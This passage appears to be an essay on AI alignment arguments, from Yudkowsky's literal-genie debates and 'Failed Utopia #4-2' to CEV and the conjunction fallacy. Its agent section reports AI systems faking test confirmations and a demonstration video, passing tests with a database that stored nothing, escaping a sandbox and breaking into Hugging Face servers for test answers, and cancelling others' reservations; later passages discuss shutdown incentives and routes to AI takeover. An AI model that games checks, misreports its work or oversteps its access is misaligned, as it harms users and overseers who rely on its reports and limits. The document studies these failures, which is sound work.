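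The smiley scenario refuted the claim that a recogniser which works on today's faces can safely be installed as the values of a far more powerful machine. It did not show that a real recogniser would accept molecular smiley faces, or that reinforcement learning must end in disaster. Yudkowsky would have done better to start with an AI that modifies people, because that example works however accurate the recogniser is. One reader of his post called tiling with smiley faces "one of the stupidest possible examples" and suggested an AI that drugs the water supply to make everybody content. Much of the later argument was about whether a clever machine could be so stupid, because Yudkowsky had started with an absurd mistake about pictures.

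### Loosemore's incoherent nanny

Richard Loosemore, a scientist at Wells College in New York State, turned Hibbard's second answer into a general argument. His paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) takes its title from an example by the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everybody on an intravenous drip. Loosemore thought that such stories contradicted themselves.

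1. The machine in the story is so intelligent that nobody can stop it.
2. A machine that intelligent knows that its reasoning can fail. Its abstract concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities contain errors, it has to cut its searches short, and changes to its reasoning engine can have unexpected effects.
3. When it proposes the drip, its programmers will tell it that they never intended this and that its design must contain an error.
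4. The story works only if the machine answers "I don't care" and treats its own conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore called this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
5. No coherent mind can know that its conclusions are fallible and act as though they were infallible.
6. The machine would therefore notice the contradiction and redesign itself, or break down. Either way, it would not become an unstoppable fanatic.

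He blamed the stories on a picture of AI as a logic engine whose goals are written as explicit statements. He preferred a design he called swarm relaxation, in which huge numbers of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. In such a system, no single goal statement can decide everything. He said that there were no working general intelligences of the first kind, while the world's roughly seven billion people were all examples of the second.

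Loosemore also asked why the machine could not contain code to check its motives against what its programmers said they wanted. Yudkowsky had called this "an extremely good idea", but warned that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore wondered why a machine that is supposed to ask before acting would rewire anybody without asking. The answer depends on how the designers write the check. If the machine needs approval for everything it does, rewiring people without asking breaks the rule. But if its goal is to make the programmers as satisfied as possible with its code, rewiring them may be the best way to achieve it.

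### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky's side rejects the fourth step, arguing that the machine can doubt all its beliefs and still go ahead. It can believe that its plan will produce the most smiles, and it might be wrong. It can also believe that the programmers didn't want this, and their protests will make it surer. But wanting smiles isn't a belief, so no evidence can show the machine that it is false. As Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2006, the AI is the code, not someone who looks the code over and hands it back if the code does the wrong thing.

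People can also understand what a desire evolved for without making that their goal. Most adults know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet many of them use contraception, and they make no logical mistake in doing so.

Suppose a machine always picks the plan with the most expected smiles. It may be 99.9% sure that its makers wanted ordinary happiness, but even certainty would not change its choice, because it only counts smiles. Now suppose its goal is to do whatever its makers meant, and each possible meaning scores a plan from 0 to 1. A world tiled with smiley faces scores 1 if they meant smiles and 0 if they meant happiness, so its expected score is 0.001. A world of happy people scores 1 if they meant happiness, so its expected score is at least 0.999. The protests would matter a great deal to this machine because they are evidence of what its makers meant.

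Loosemore's argument is good for the second machine, but he needed it to cover the first too, which isn't contradicting itself. He also doubts that real AIs would have a goal as simple as a single formula, and that objection is harder to dismiss. But human history shows that a mind made of many weak constraints can still settle on aims that other people find appalling.

Rob Bensinger, who summed up the reply as "The genie knows, but doesn't care", agreed with Hibbard in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that it may make no sense to imagine a superintelligence too dumb to understand human values. But he worried that a seed AI might be able to design its successors before it could understand what people value, and that by the time it understood, the goal would already be in place. A commenter called TheAncientGeek objected that this assumes designers will keep the goal separate from everything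 else in the machine. If the machine's moral sense could develop along with its other abilities, it should improve as they did. That is possible, but Bostrom's reason for expecting machines to protect their goals applies here, so designers would have to give the machine the goal of keeping its values open to correction.

### Do language models refute the literal genie?

By the early 2020s, people could test this question by giving requests to real machines. Language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text and then train further to follow instructions, usually grasp what people mean, including much that they leave unsaid. If you ask one how to get your mother out of a burning building, it won't suggest blowing up the building, which is what the Outcome Pump did.

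Some LessWrong readers concluded that the literal genie had not appeared, since models had learned common sense from human writing without anyone first having to write down a complete human morality. Yudkowsky answered, as in his 2024 note on the Outcome Pump, that he had never doubted a superintelligence would understand what people meant, and that the question was whether anyone could easily make it care.

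His critics replied that this misdescribed the evidence, because the models understand the intended instruction and, to a large extent, carry it out. This is a strong reply. If caring about what people mean shows in what a machine does, the models have shown at least some of it. Their success also supports Hibbard on one point, that a machine can learn a blurry human category from examples well enough to use it in situations its makers never listed.

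It also counts against Bensinger's order of events. As one reader pointed out, AI reached a good understanding of human wishes before it became dangerously powerful, so developers can use that understanding as a training target. They still have to find out whether training produces a machine that shares the aim or one that behaves well for some other reason.

Another reader gave a small example of a model that had the relevant knowledge but did not follow the instruction. Every week for about a year, the reader asked ChatGPT for a non-rhyming poem, and it rhymed every time, although it could explain in a separate session what rhyme was. An older, less capable model without the extra training meant to make ChatGPT helpful wrote a non-rhyming poem easily, so that training had probably caused the fault, which nobody at OpenAI had wanted.

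Yudkowsky's defenders can also say that he was predicting the behaviour of machines far more capable than these chatbots. That is a fair reading, and it means that the chatbots' politeness cannot refute his prediction. It also means that people could not fully test the prediction until they had built the machines he warns about.

### Agents that pass the test and defeat its purpose

Newer evidence comes from AI agents, language models connected to tools that let them act over many steps. In 2025 the programmer Dan Luu asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change to a program that had introduced a bug. Luu writes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that the agent gave several wrong answers, then named a plausible change and said that a test had confirmed it. When Luu asked for a video, the agent supplied a convincing one in which the feature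 worked before the change and failed after it. Luu then tried the same thing by hand and did not find the bug. The agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) reports a case described by the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the new version passed its tests but no longer stored data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each expected answer on demand.

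In *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), Stoica and his colleagues use the case to separate two problems, which they call a requirement gap and a model gap. The requirement gap was that nobody had written down that the database must keep whatever values its users give it. The model gap was that the tests used predictable values, while real users store arbitrary ones. They argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. Stoica and his colleagues work on ordinary software, and their argument is close to what Yudkowsky said about wishes and about tanks.

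The most serious case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally prevent hacking. According to Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, the company put the model in an isolated environment without internet access. The model broke out, worked out that the AI company Hugging Face probably held the test answers, and broke into its servers using stolen credentials and previously unknown security flaws. It was trying to get a high score, and nobody had told it to attack anyone. *AIs as Modern Genies*, also by Schneier and Raghavan, describes an agent that got somebody into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

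These cases make Hibbard's contradiction look much less contradictory. The model that broke into a well-defended company was highly capable, and it used that ability to get a score that no longer measured what its makers wanted to know. Luu's agent must have had a good idea of what a real demonstration would look like to fake one so well. Knowing what was wanted without caring about it explains what these systems did better than misunderstanding does, although nobody can infer an agent's motives from its behaviour with much confidence.

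We can't tell from these cases how common such behaviour is, because people write about the startling ones. The Register, quoted by a reader of Schneier's blog, reported that after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation, or about one in 47,000 runs. That is rare, but agents perform many tasks, and milder shortcuts are probably much more frequent.

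Broader tests give similar results but don't isolate the cause. In *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, agents were generally weakest at working out conditions that the user had left unstated. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) describes a study in which systems that scored above 90 on the examples they were given averaged 9.9 on tests they had not seen. Some had adapted to the examples, much as the tank network adapted to the weather. Others failed to run, so the drop is not a measure of literal-mindedness.

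### The genie coefficient

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan want to measure the problem. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) defines the coefficient as the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. Human judges have to assess the gap, because the standard is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean.

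They distinguish two kinds of genie. A Dionysus genie, named after the god who granted Midas his wish, misinterprets the request, as when you ask for coffee and it buys a plantation. A golem genie does what you asked but causes harm in the process, for instance by hacking an airline to book your flight. Neither category includes ordinary mistakes, such as fetching the wrong quarter's figures, or cases where an attacker has tricked the agent.

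A benchmark would put agents in an isolated copy of a real system, with tools they could misuse and some tasks that nobody could complete honestly. Scorers would judge each agent by its worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would do. They would test the same model with different amounts of freedom, because Schneier and Raghavan attribute genie behaviour to the model together with the software that gives it tools and permissions. They would also have to check that agents did the work, since an agent that refused every task or asked endless questions would otherwise get a perfect score.

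This is still only a proposal. Schneier and Raghavan gave no formula and scored no models, and nobody seems to have published a formula or scores since. EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) disputes their claim that tests of intent are lacking, arguing that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared.

AI companies compete on benchmarks, which Schneier and Raghavan see as a reason to create this one. But as the database that stored nothing suggests, a company could train a model to avoid the traps in the test without making it better at respecting what people mean. A reader of Schneier's blog noticed the irony of restraining AI's relentless pursuit of targets by giving companies, which also pursue targets relentlessly, a new target. The reader thought the benchmark might still be worthwhile, because people can think much harder about a few benchmark goals than about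 the countless hasty requests that agents receive every day.

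## What goes wrong when a friendly AI is almost right?

A near miss is an AI that gets most of what people value right and the rest wrong. Its failure is harder to judge than that of an agent that breaks into another company's servers to raise its test score, which its makers would plainly reject. The world a near miss creates is full of healthy people who have reason to be grateful to it.

A friendly AI that is almost right fails less obviously than a paperclip maximiser that kills everyone. It cures diseases and ends wars, so anyone who inspects its work will find plenty to approve of, and can detect the missing value only by noticing what is absent. It may also make people content with the result, in which case asking them whether they are happy will not reveal the fault.

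How much it matters that an AI fails to provide one value depends on how values combine. Suppose ten things contribute equally to a life worth living, and an AI provides nine of them fully and the tenth not at all. If their worth adds up, people get 90% of the best possible life, but if it multiplies, so that none of them counts for much without the others, people get nothing. Readers who agree on every fact about a near miss may still disagree about how bad it is because they disagree about how values combine.

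In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky expected rapid self-improvement to produce an unFriendly AI by default. Researchers with shallow insights would build it, and its values might drift as it changed itself. He thought this was more likely than a near miss, which requires makers who have solved most of the problem. But coming closer to a solution is not always safer. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, one speaker asked how "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" are distributed around Friendly ones in the space of possible designs. An AI with no interest in people would use their atoms for something else, but one that cares about them in slightly the wrong way has a reason to keep them alive, perhaps in a condition they would hate.

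### "Failed Utopia #4-2"

Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2", published on 21 January 2009, is about a much milder case. Stephen Grass wakes up in a windowless stone cell where things fall too slowly. His scars have faded and a fingertip he lost years ago has grown back, but his wedding ring is gone. The most beautiful woman he has ever seen is in the cell with him. She is five minutes old, and she is crying and insisting that none of this is her fault.

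A withered figure appears and tells them a fable. A fool who was very nearly wise found a lamp with an infant genie in it. He knew the tales about badly worded wishes, so he raised the genie himself and taught it what makes people happy. He wished only for people to be happy, because he thought this contained every other wish. When the genie asked about drugs, pleasant lies and lives arranged from outside, he added safeguards, eventually 107 of them. Then the genie grew up in about three hours. The woman explains that the genie is an artificial intelligence.

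The AI has stopped Stephen from ageing, set guards in the air to prevent lethal violence, and made his body repair any lesser injury. He can live on cake. He and his neighbours will have to reinvent technology, but the climate is mild and food is easy to gather. The AI has also concluded that men and women cannot make each other as happy as possible, so it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away (readers assumed Venus). It has created a new kind of partner for each sex, and the men's are called verthandi. Stephen will not see his wife, Helen, or his daughter for decades.

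When Stephen protests, the AI tells him that it can already predict his arguments and knows how people would have wanted it programmed. "I know all this already, but I was not programmed to care," it says, which is much the same answer Yudkowsky's side later gave Loosemore. Stephen asks it to die. It replies that 89.8% of humanity has now asked for this, and that one of the precautions will take effect at 90%. A moment later it vanishes. Stephen walks outside and vomits on the grass of Mars.

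### What the 107 precautions left open

The story mentions only a few of the precautions, and the AI obeys them all.

| Precaution | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Never want to lie | It tells Stephen the truth once he can do nothing about it. |
| Never want to arrange people's lives | It moves everyone to a new world and leaves them to lead their own lives there. |
| Never want to tamper with minds | It replaces the people around each mind. |
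| Stop when 90% of humanity has asked it to die | It stops, and everything it has done remains in place. |

The rule against altering minds does the most damage. According to the AI, what men and women want from each other can't be reconciled without changing their minds, so it changes whom they live with instead. Some couples might have accepted a small change to their own desires, but the rule forbids this even for volunteers. Nothing on the list forbids abducting the whole human race. As with the Outcome Pump, ruling out one way to grant a wish makes the others more likely.

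The AI serves a long list of values, including health, long life, safety, pleasure, companionship and worthwhile work. It gives no weight to promises, or to loyalty to a person who is not the best available match. Above all, it has no rule to respect a refusal. Its maker deliberately left this rule out because he knew people can be wrong about what will make them happy. The AI concedes that Stephen is not really mistaken, but goes ahead because his objection isn't on its list of values.

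The shutdown rule works too late to guard against this. Readers asked why the fool had not chosen a threshold of 50% or 70%. A lower threshold would have removed the AI slightly sooner, but people could demand its death only after they learned what it had done, and by then they were on another planet. Shutting it down also removed the only thing that could have taken them home. The fool needed a rule that required approval before the AI acted.

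### Partners made to order

The story uses an idea from *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), which Yudkowsky posted just before it. The essay starts with a joke from an internet chat that living in a volcano lair with catgirls would be a vast improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky took this half seriously as a minimum standard, because a grand vision of the future ought to be at least as much fun. But he objected to the catgirls, by which he meant romantic partners with no minds of their own.

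He argued that love between two people may be the most complicated enjoyable thing that humans do. Each has to deal with another mind, and sympathy makes one wince when the other does. With a mindless partner, love becomes a single-player game and human life becomes simpler. He feared that losing even one major value could make existence sterile.

Yudkowsky accepted that there was a real problem to solve. Neither sex evolved to make the other happy, and graphs of how often men and women would like to have sex would not match. He could easily imagine the sexes retreating to opposite sides of the galaxy with their ideal companions. He guessed that a few psychological nudges to both sexes, which the fool's rule about minds forbids, could remove 90% of the needless frustration while still leaving people to love partners who weren't tailored to their wishes.

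In the story, however, the verthandi are conscious, and the one in Stephen's cell feels pity, guilt and fear. A man who fell in love with her would be dealing with another mind, so the complaint about single-player games no longer applies. The worries about a partner made to suit you and about the division of humanity remain, but Yudkowsky was less sure of those in the essay. He wanted humankind to stay together for the time being, but admitted he could not show why this should bind people who did not share that wish. He also mentioned an objection to making a conscious being for somebody else's benefit, but set it aside. The story therefore tests a weaker argument than the one in the essay, which probably helps explain what happened next.

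### Readers who wanted to move in

Many LessWrong readers liked the world that Yudkowsky had presented as a failure. Nobody there would grow old, be murdered or be lonely, and the separated sexes could meet again in a few decades if they wished. One reader proposed a poll on whether people would prefer this world or permanent 2009 living standards, including old age and third-world poverty. Another thought most people alive would prefer the "failure" to their current lives.

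Yudkowsky was taken aback. He suspected his readers were being contrary and would have attacked this world if he had called it a successful utopia. He wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. But he admitted that he would probably press a button to swap the real world for Stephen's, because people were dying every day and the swap would give people more time to work on a better AI.

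So Yudkowsky and his critics hardly disagreed about the ranking. Suppose, with invented scores, that the present world rates 30, Stephen's world 60 and the best achievable future 100. The AI has doubled the value of the world but fallen 40 points short of what it could have achieved. One reader suggested the word "mehtopia" for a future much better than ours and much worse than it could be, and Yudkowsky liked it.

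An author who uses a near miss in a counterexample test has to say what the outcome is worse than. Almost everybody in Stephen's world has objected, so the story refutes the claim that an AI built to make people happy, with a long list of precautions, would do only what people would agree to. It doesn't refute the claim that such an AI would improve on the present.

Other readers found fault with the plot. One asked why an AI that could predict every argument did not foresee that people would demand its death, which it could have avoided by doing nothing. Yudkowsky answered that he had imagined a simple rule to shut down, with no penalty attached. An AI that counted shutdown as a loss would plan to avoid it. If it counted shutdown as an enormous gain, it would provoke people as quickly as possible. He noted that this would explain the whole story, though he had not meant the programmer to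 be that stupid.

His answer only partly resolves the difficulty. Even if the AI is indifferent to being shut down, it had a reason to break the news gently, because it wants people to be happy and could presumably have done more for them if it had lasted longer. The 90% figure is also odd, as one reader pointed out, because it apparently includes children. Children under five made up about 9% of the world's population in 2009, so nearly everybody old enough to speak must have asked for the AI's death within minutes. These flaws in the story don't undermine its moral argument, because the separation doesn't depend on how the AI ends.

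A more damaging complaint was that the story assumes there are exactly two genders and that everyone is heterosexual, and that it treats the other sex as useful only for romance. One reader remarked that a five-year-old would ask about friends who are girls. Stephen never mentions a female friend or colleague, and the AI does not explain what happened to gay people. A defender replied that the story covers about ten minutes in the life of one man in shock, and that its machine is meant to have overlooked something.

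Both sides have a point, and their disagreement shows a weakness of near-miss stories in general. Readers are meant to notice which values the AI has left out, but they can't always tell the AI's omissions from the author's. Yudkowsky may have meant the machine to leave out friendship between men and women as part of the lesson, or he may not have thought of it, in which case he made the same mistake as the fool.

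### "Through friendship and ponies"

"Friendship Is Optimal" (2012), by the LessWrong user Iceman, is a longer story about a machine that gets nearly everything right. Iceman described it as being about "an optimizer", a machine that pursues a goal as effectively as it can. According to TV Tropes, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on its cartoon *My Little Pony*. Hanna, who runs the game studio and is a leading expert on AI, builds an AI version of the cartoon's Princess Celestia. The AI's one basic drive is to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies.

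The first part of that goal is better than the nearly wise fool's wish. It covers everything people value, so the AI cannot treat a promise to a wife as an obstacle to happiness. The damage comes from the last part, "through friendship and ponies", which restricts the AI to lives that contain both. It picks the best of those for each person. Suppose a woman's present life satisfies her values to a level of 40, the best life open to her as a pony would reach 80, and the best as a human being would reach 100. The AI will work to move her from 40 to 80. It can understand that 100 is possible, but because of the clause it will never offer her that life.

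Someone who values remaining human therefore loses, no matter how accurately the AI reads her mind. A LessWrong reader observed that ponies are strange enough to make the story somebody else's wish fulfilment, which helps most people notice the restriction. A clause such as "through friendship and good conversation" would be the same kind of restriction, but far fewer readers would object to it.

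The AI also promises that everything will be "completely consensual", and it needs people's agreement before uploading them to its world, Equestria. But it understands human psychology thoroughly and gains increasing influence over the outside world. According to TV Tropes, it could eventually arrange events so that almost anyone would agree, as a reluctant character called Lars discovers. Those who stay behind watch civilisation slowly collapse, which gives them another reason to go.

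The AI can ask again after every refusal, and it needs only one yes because an upload is permanent. Someone with a 5% chance of agreeing in any month has about a 95% chance of agreeing within five years. The AI can also raise the monthly chance by choosing when to ask and by making things go wrong in the person's life beforehand. A consent rule protects people only if whoever is asking can't control the circumstances in which they answer.

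In a review of *Friendship is Optimal*, posted under the same title on a forum for the fictional Eldraeverse setting, the reviewer thinks humanity in the story was absurdly lucky, since most people survive as recognisable minds and have their values satisfied. The reviewer would still want "rather tighter consent rules", which might forbid the AI to ask for consent twice or to influence a person's life before asking, or might guarantee a way back.

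Stephen Grass's AI ignored his refusal, so the obvious fix was a rule requiring consent. Iceman's AI has such a rule and satisfies it by getting people to consent. The rule also doesn't protect anyone the AI has no duty to ask. TV Tropes raises the question of what happened to inhabited planets when the AI harvested their resources, and Prime Intellect's aliens had the same problem. Iceman's story was received much like Yudkowsky's. TV Tropes reports that some people needed to be told that it was cosmic horror, and a LessWrong reader was puzzled that Yudkowsky disliked the world it portrayed.

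### Coherent extrapolated volition

In the comments on "Failed Utopia #4-2", a reader challenged Yudkowsky to spoil another wish, for a future that would not make the reader regret the wish. The wish relied on the judgement of the reader at the moment of wishing, informed about every aspect of the future. Others suggested that the genie could remove the capacity for regret, kill the wisher, or erase all memory of the wish, but these tricks affect only the later person, not the one whose judgement counts.

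Yudkowsky had already proposed something similar for the whole of humanity. In his 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), he tried to avoid writing any list of values into an AI. He began with a man who has to choose between two boxes. The man wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. His decision conflicts with what he wants, so a helpful person who knew where the diamond was would give him box B.

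CEV extends this by having the AI extrapolate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would then look for coherence, meaning wishes on which these improved versions of people agree. Where their wishes conflict, or where the AI cannot tell what they would be, it should hold back. Yudkowsky also wanted it to require much stronger agreement to act on humanity's behalf than to refrain from something people would regret. The nearly wise fool reversed this, since his AI could act without any agreement and stopped only when 90% of humanity objected.

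The programmers would not have to decide whether pleasure matters more than loyalty. If they belonged to a society that kept slaves, a successful extrapolation would let the AI outgrow their views. Yudkowsky also hoped that people would have less reason to fight over who built the AI if it did not favour its builders' values. He saw CEV as a first step that might be replaced by some other arrangement if people would want that.

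One objection is that improved people might not agree. Some disagreements come from ignorance and would disappear as people learned more, but others may be fundamental. If little agreement is left, a cautious AI would do almost nothing. For a less cautious one, somebody would have to write a rule for settling conflicts.

Another problem is that the programmers' values re-enter through their choice of method. They have to decide whose wishes count, and if they include only living people, animals and future people depend on how much living people care about them. They also have to decide what counts as an improvement. A reader raised this difficulty about the wish without regret. No human mind can take in everything about a future, so the AI must either enlarge the imagined person's mind, perhaps turning them into somebody else, or keep some facts from them. The order in which a person learns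 things may also affect the result. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate people as they would wish it to, but it needs a starting method before it can find out what they would wish.

Predicting what billions of people would want after long reflection could itself do harm. An AI might create real people by imagining them, as in entry 22 of Yudkowsky's failure table.

A practical objection is that nobody knew how to build any of this. Yudkowsky warned in the paper that arguing about what an AI should want is fun and distracting, but useless until someone can make an AI want anything in particular. He soon considered the paper out of date. It is better understood as a description of what a solution should achieve than as a design.

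The hardest problem is recognising success. If the AI announced a result that horrified everyone, it might have made a mistake or understood something they had not. Yudkowsky considered having a last judge, a person who could look at the predicted outcome and veto it. That person would have to judge a strange future largely by how it looked, as readers of a story do.

### Why good futures are hard to write

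Two of Yudkowsky's essays from the same month give reasons to distrust such a judge. *Serious Stories* (2009) begins with a complaint George Orwell had also made, that nobody would want to live in any of the utopias people have invented. Yudkowsky blamed this partly on the requirements of storytelling. Manuals for writers say that every scene must end in disaster, and his own early fiction failed because he kept letting things go well for his characters. Yet most people go for years without the dangers found in stories and do not feel that their lives are emptier for it. He concluded that the best story and the best life have to meet different criteria.

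He also had other explanations. Perhaps readers need to see characters strive, and pain is just the easiest way to show it. Or perhaps happiness is too mild to convey in writing, because people can feel much more intense pain than pleasure. A novice can cause agony with one kick, but nobody knows an equally quick way to cause equal delight.

But he did not entirely dismiss the connection between stories and lives. He had once pictured a good AI as a safe genie that removed any problem on request, and couldn't think of a single story set in such a world. He later decided that this might have been a useful warning about that world. Part of him favoured a future with broken legs and broken hearts but no broken people, where there would still be something to write about. He was not sure whether this was wisdom or just fear of too large a change.

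In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future which really was better would shock us. If Benjamin Franklin arrived in the twenty-first century, he might agree that life has improved since the eighteenth, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky tried to invent a better world in which he himself would feel out of place. For example, he got rid of science textbooks and made it rude to discuss science in public, so that everyone could have the pleasure of discovery. To his surprise, he found the result more attractive than any of his serious proposals, which he had designed to sound safe. He added that being shocking doesn't make an idea right, because most possible changes are for the worse.

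This makes it risky to judge a safety proposal by a story about the world it would produce. Readers may reject a good proposal because a faithful account of its results would be dull or alarming, or favour a bad one because its faults make for drama. One reader called Stephen's world "a pretty good world" if you optimise for drama, and another liked the quest to reunite the sexes, which exists only because the AI separated them.

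First reactions are a poor guide to whether a future is good, since Franklin would be horrified by a better world and Stephen is horrified by one that Yudkowsky meant as a failure. Whether people adjust is not much better as a guide, because Stephen's AI expects him to be much happier within about a week. A reader posting as Z. M. Davis found this adjustment the most horrifying part of the story, because by the time the men and women could build spacecraft, they would no longer want each other back. He immediately gave SIAI twenty dollars. Four years later, in what appears to be a reply to his own comment, he wrote that Stephen's world was much better than the present one and that his horror had been partly a display of his politics.

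## Can an invented story count as evidence?

Z. M. Davis donated to SIAI because of events in a short story. By then, Yudkowsky had spent years warning people not to treat invented events as if someone had observed them. He called this mistake generalization from fictional evidence, a phrase from a talk he gave in 2003, and explained why it is a mistake in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007).

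### Yudkowsky's case against fictional evidence

When Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI, people's first response more than half the time was to mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Nobody claimed that these stories were true, but he still thought them a bad place to start, partly because storytellers choose exciting events. He quoted Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such a film wouldn't be much fun to watch, though that outcome may be much more probable than a war in which heroes fight off robots.

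Correcting for drama would not solve the problem, because a story has to commit to one course of events, while an analyst can admit to not knowing what will happen. Yudkowsky made the point with a parody in which the hero, boarding an alien ship, carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% probability and a black discus with 45% probability.

A film also sets the starting point for discussion. Yudkowsky explained this in terms of bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of remaining possibilities. If a prediction as specific as *The Matrix* is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, it takes 98 bits to narrow them to four and only two more to pick one. Someone who asks whether AIs will put people into capsules has singled out that scenario without the first 98 bits of evidence. The question also makes people think about robot armies and who would win, and they forget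 to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have.

People can treat a film as evidence even when they know it is fiction. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, when the war in the *Terminator* films was due. Yet if you say "suppose we build a very smart AI", people ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet. Yudkowsky once made a similar mistake. Somebody cited a character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that connecting brains to computers would not make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the character was fictional and had never had any hardware. He allowed that Vinge's choice might be weak evidence of what Vinge himself expected.

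### Do his own stories escape the charge?

Yudkowsky published the Outcome Pump story in the same year as *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. In the comments on that essay, one reader remarked that his blog posts rarely contain probability distributions either. Ten years later, another enjoyed the irony that Yudkowsky had since written a long Harry Potter fan fiction to teach people how to reason.

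A reader called Kaj asked whether a writer could mention *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* to show one way a machine's morality might break down in conditions its designer had not foreseen. Someone replied that the novel would make the problem clearer but would probably also make readers overestimate that particular risk. Fiction could also make people underestimate a risk. The same person had given a talk on self-replicating killing machines, which people know from Fred Saberhagen's novels, and noticed that some listeners did not take the danger seriously because it sounded like science fiction.

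Yudkowsky defended his fiction in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (Yudkowsky, 2009), after publishing "Three Worlds Collide", a story about aliens who want to rid humanity of pain. One reader had noticed agreeing with him more after reading the story, and took this as a sign of manipulation. Robin Hanson pointed out that people's moral beliefs depend on which dilemmas they consider and in what order, so a good writer can steer those beliefs. Hanson preferred to read philosophers who argue openly.

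Yudkowsky answered that he had published the explicit arguments first, and that a story can communicate an experience that a list of propositions can't. He called *Uncle Tom's Cabin* a valid argument against slavery because it makes readers feel what slaves suffered, and judgements about slavery should depend on that suffering. He also thought lying was harder in fiction, because it takes more effort to write a believable story in which slavery is good for the slave than to assert that it is. But that difficulty didn't stop defenders of slavery from answering *Uncle Tom's Cabin* with novels full of contented slaves.

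Yudkowsky knew that stories convey large numbers poorly. In a debate on SL4 about whether to torture one person or let an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye, Stuart Armstrong posted a short story about the torture victim. Yudkowsky tried to reply with about a thousand lines that each read "DUST SPECK", but the mailing software blocked the message.

Yudkowsky remained undecided about longer fiction set in the future, because some readers would generalize from it however often he warned them, and because no story can portray its author's uncertainty. He had no such doubts about using short stories to make philosophical points. This distinction is reasonable, and it allows the Outcome Pump and the molecular smiley faces, which only have to be possible. But these examples can still shape what readers think about next.

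An author also cannot count on readers to draw the intended lesson. One reader of "Three Worlds Collide" came away more sympathetic to the aliens. Another complained that the ending in which the aliens get their way was short and dull, while the other ending had two parts and most of the good ideas. A third could not tell what conclusion Yudkowsky wanted people to reach. Hanson's worry about sneaky persuasion assumes that fiction sways readers more reliably than it seems to.

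### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

Adding an event to a story cannot make the story more probable. Every world in which both A and B happen is a world in which B happens, so "A and B" cannot be more likely than B alone. Thinking otherwise is what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The more detailed prediction had to be less likely, but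 the experts who read it rated it more than three times as likely.

No expert contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. That makes the result more relevant to stories, since readers of a scenario don't usually see the bare outcome beside it for comparison. Adding an invasion as the cause made it easier to imagine how relations might break down. Students made the same mistake with a flood in North America that drowns more than a thousand people. They put the probability of such a flood at 2.2%, but the probability of one caused by an earthquake in California at 3.1%.

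An AI takeover story might have ten steps, such as a company building a very capable system, the system concealing its aims, and nobody noticing. If each step has a probability of 0.8 given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the first five is about 0.33, and the probability of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. But each step helps explain how the next could happen, so adding steps may make the story feel more convincing even though it lowers the probability.

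Tversky and Kahneman also found a way to reduce the error. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, which can't be larger than the first. When they asked how many out of 100 men instead, the error rate fell to 25%, and it fell to 11% when people first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Readers of a scenario could try the same thing by imagining 100 worlds in which the first four steps happen and estimating in how many the fifth does too.

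### Many routes to one outcome

An outcome can be likely even if every particular story about it is unlikely. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) agreed with critics' complaints about stories with many burdensome details. He responded by describing several paths, any one of which could end badly. An AI might escape from its makers, or they might release it on purpose to make money. It might also stay officially confined while a company followed its advice so faithfully that the AI was effectively in charge.

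*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the general rule. If a disaster requires several conditions at once, it is at most as probable as the least probable of them. If any one condition is enough, the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable of them. For example, if five independent routes to disaster each have a probability of 0.107, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − 0.107)⁵, or about 0.43.

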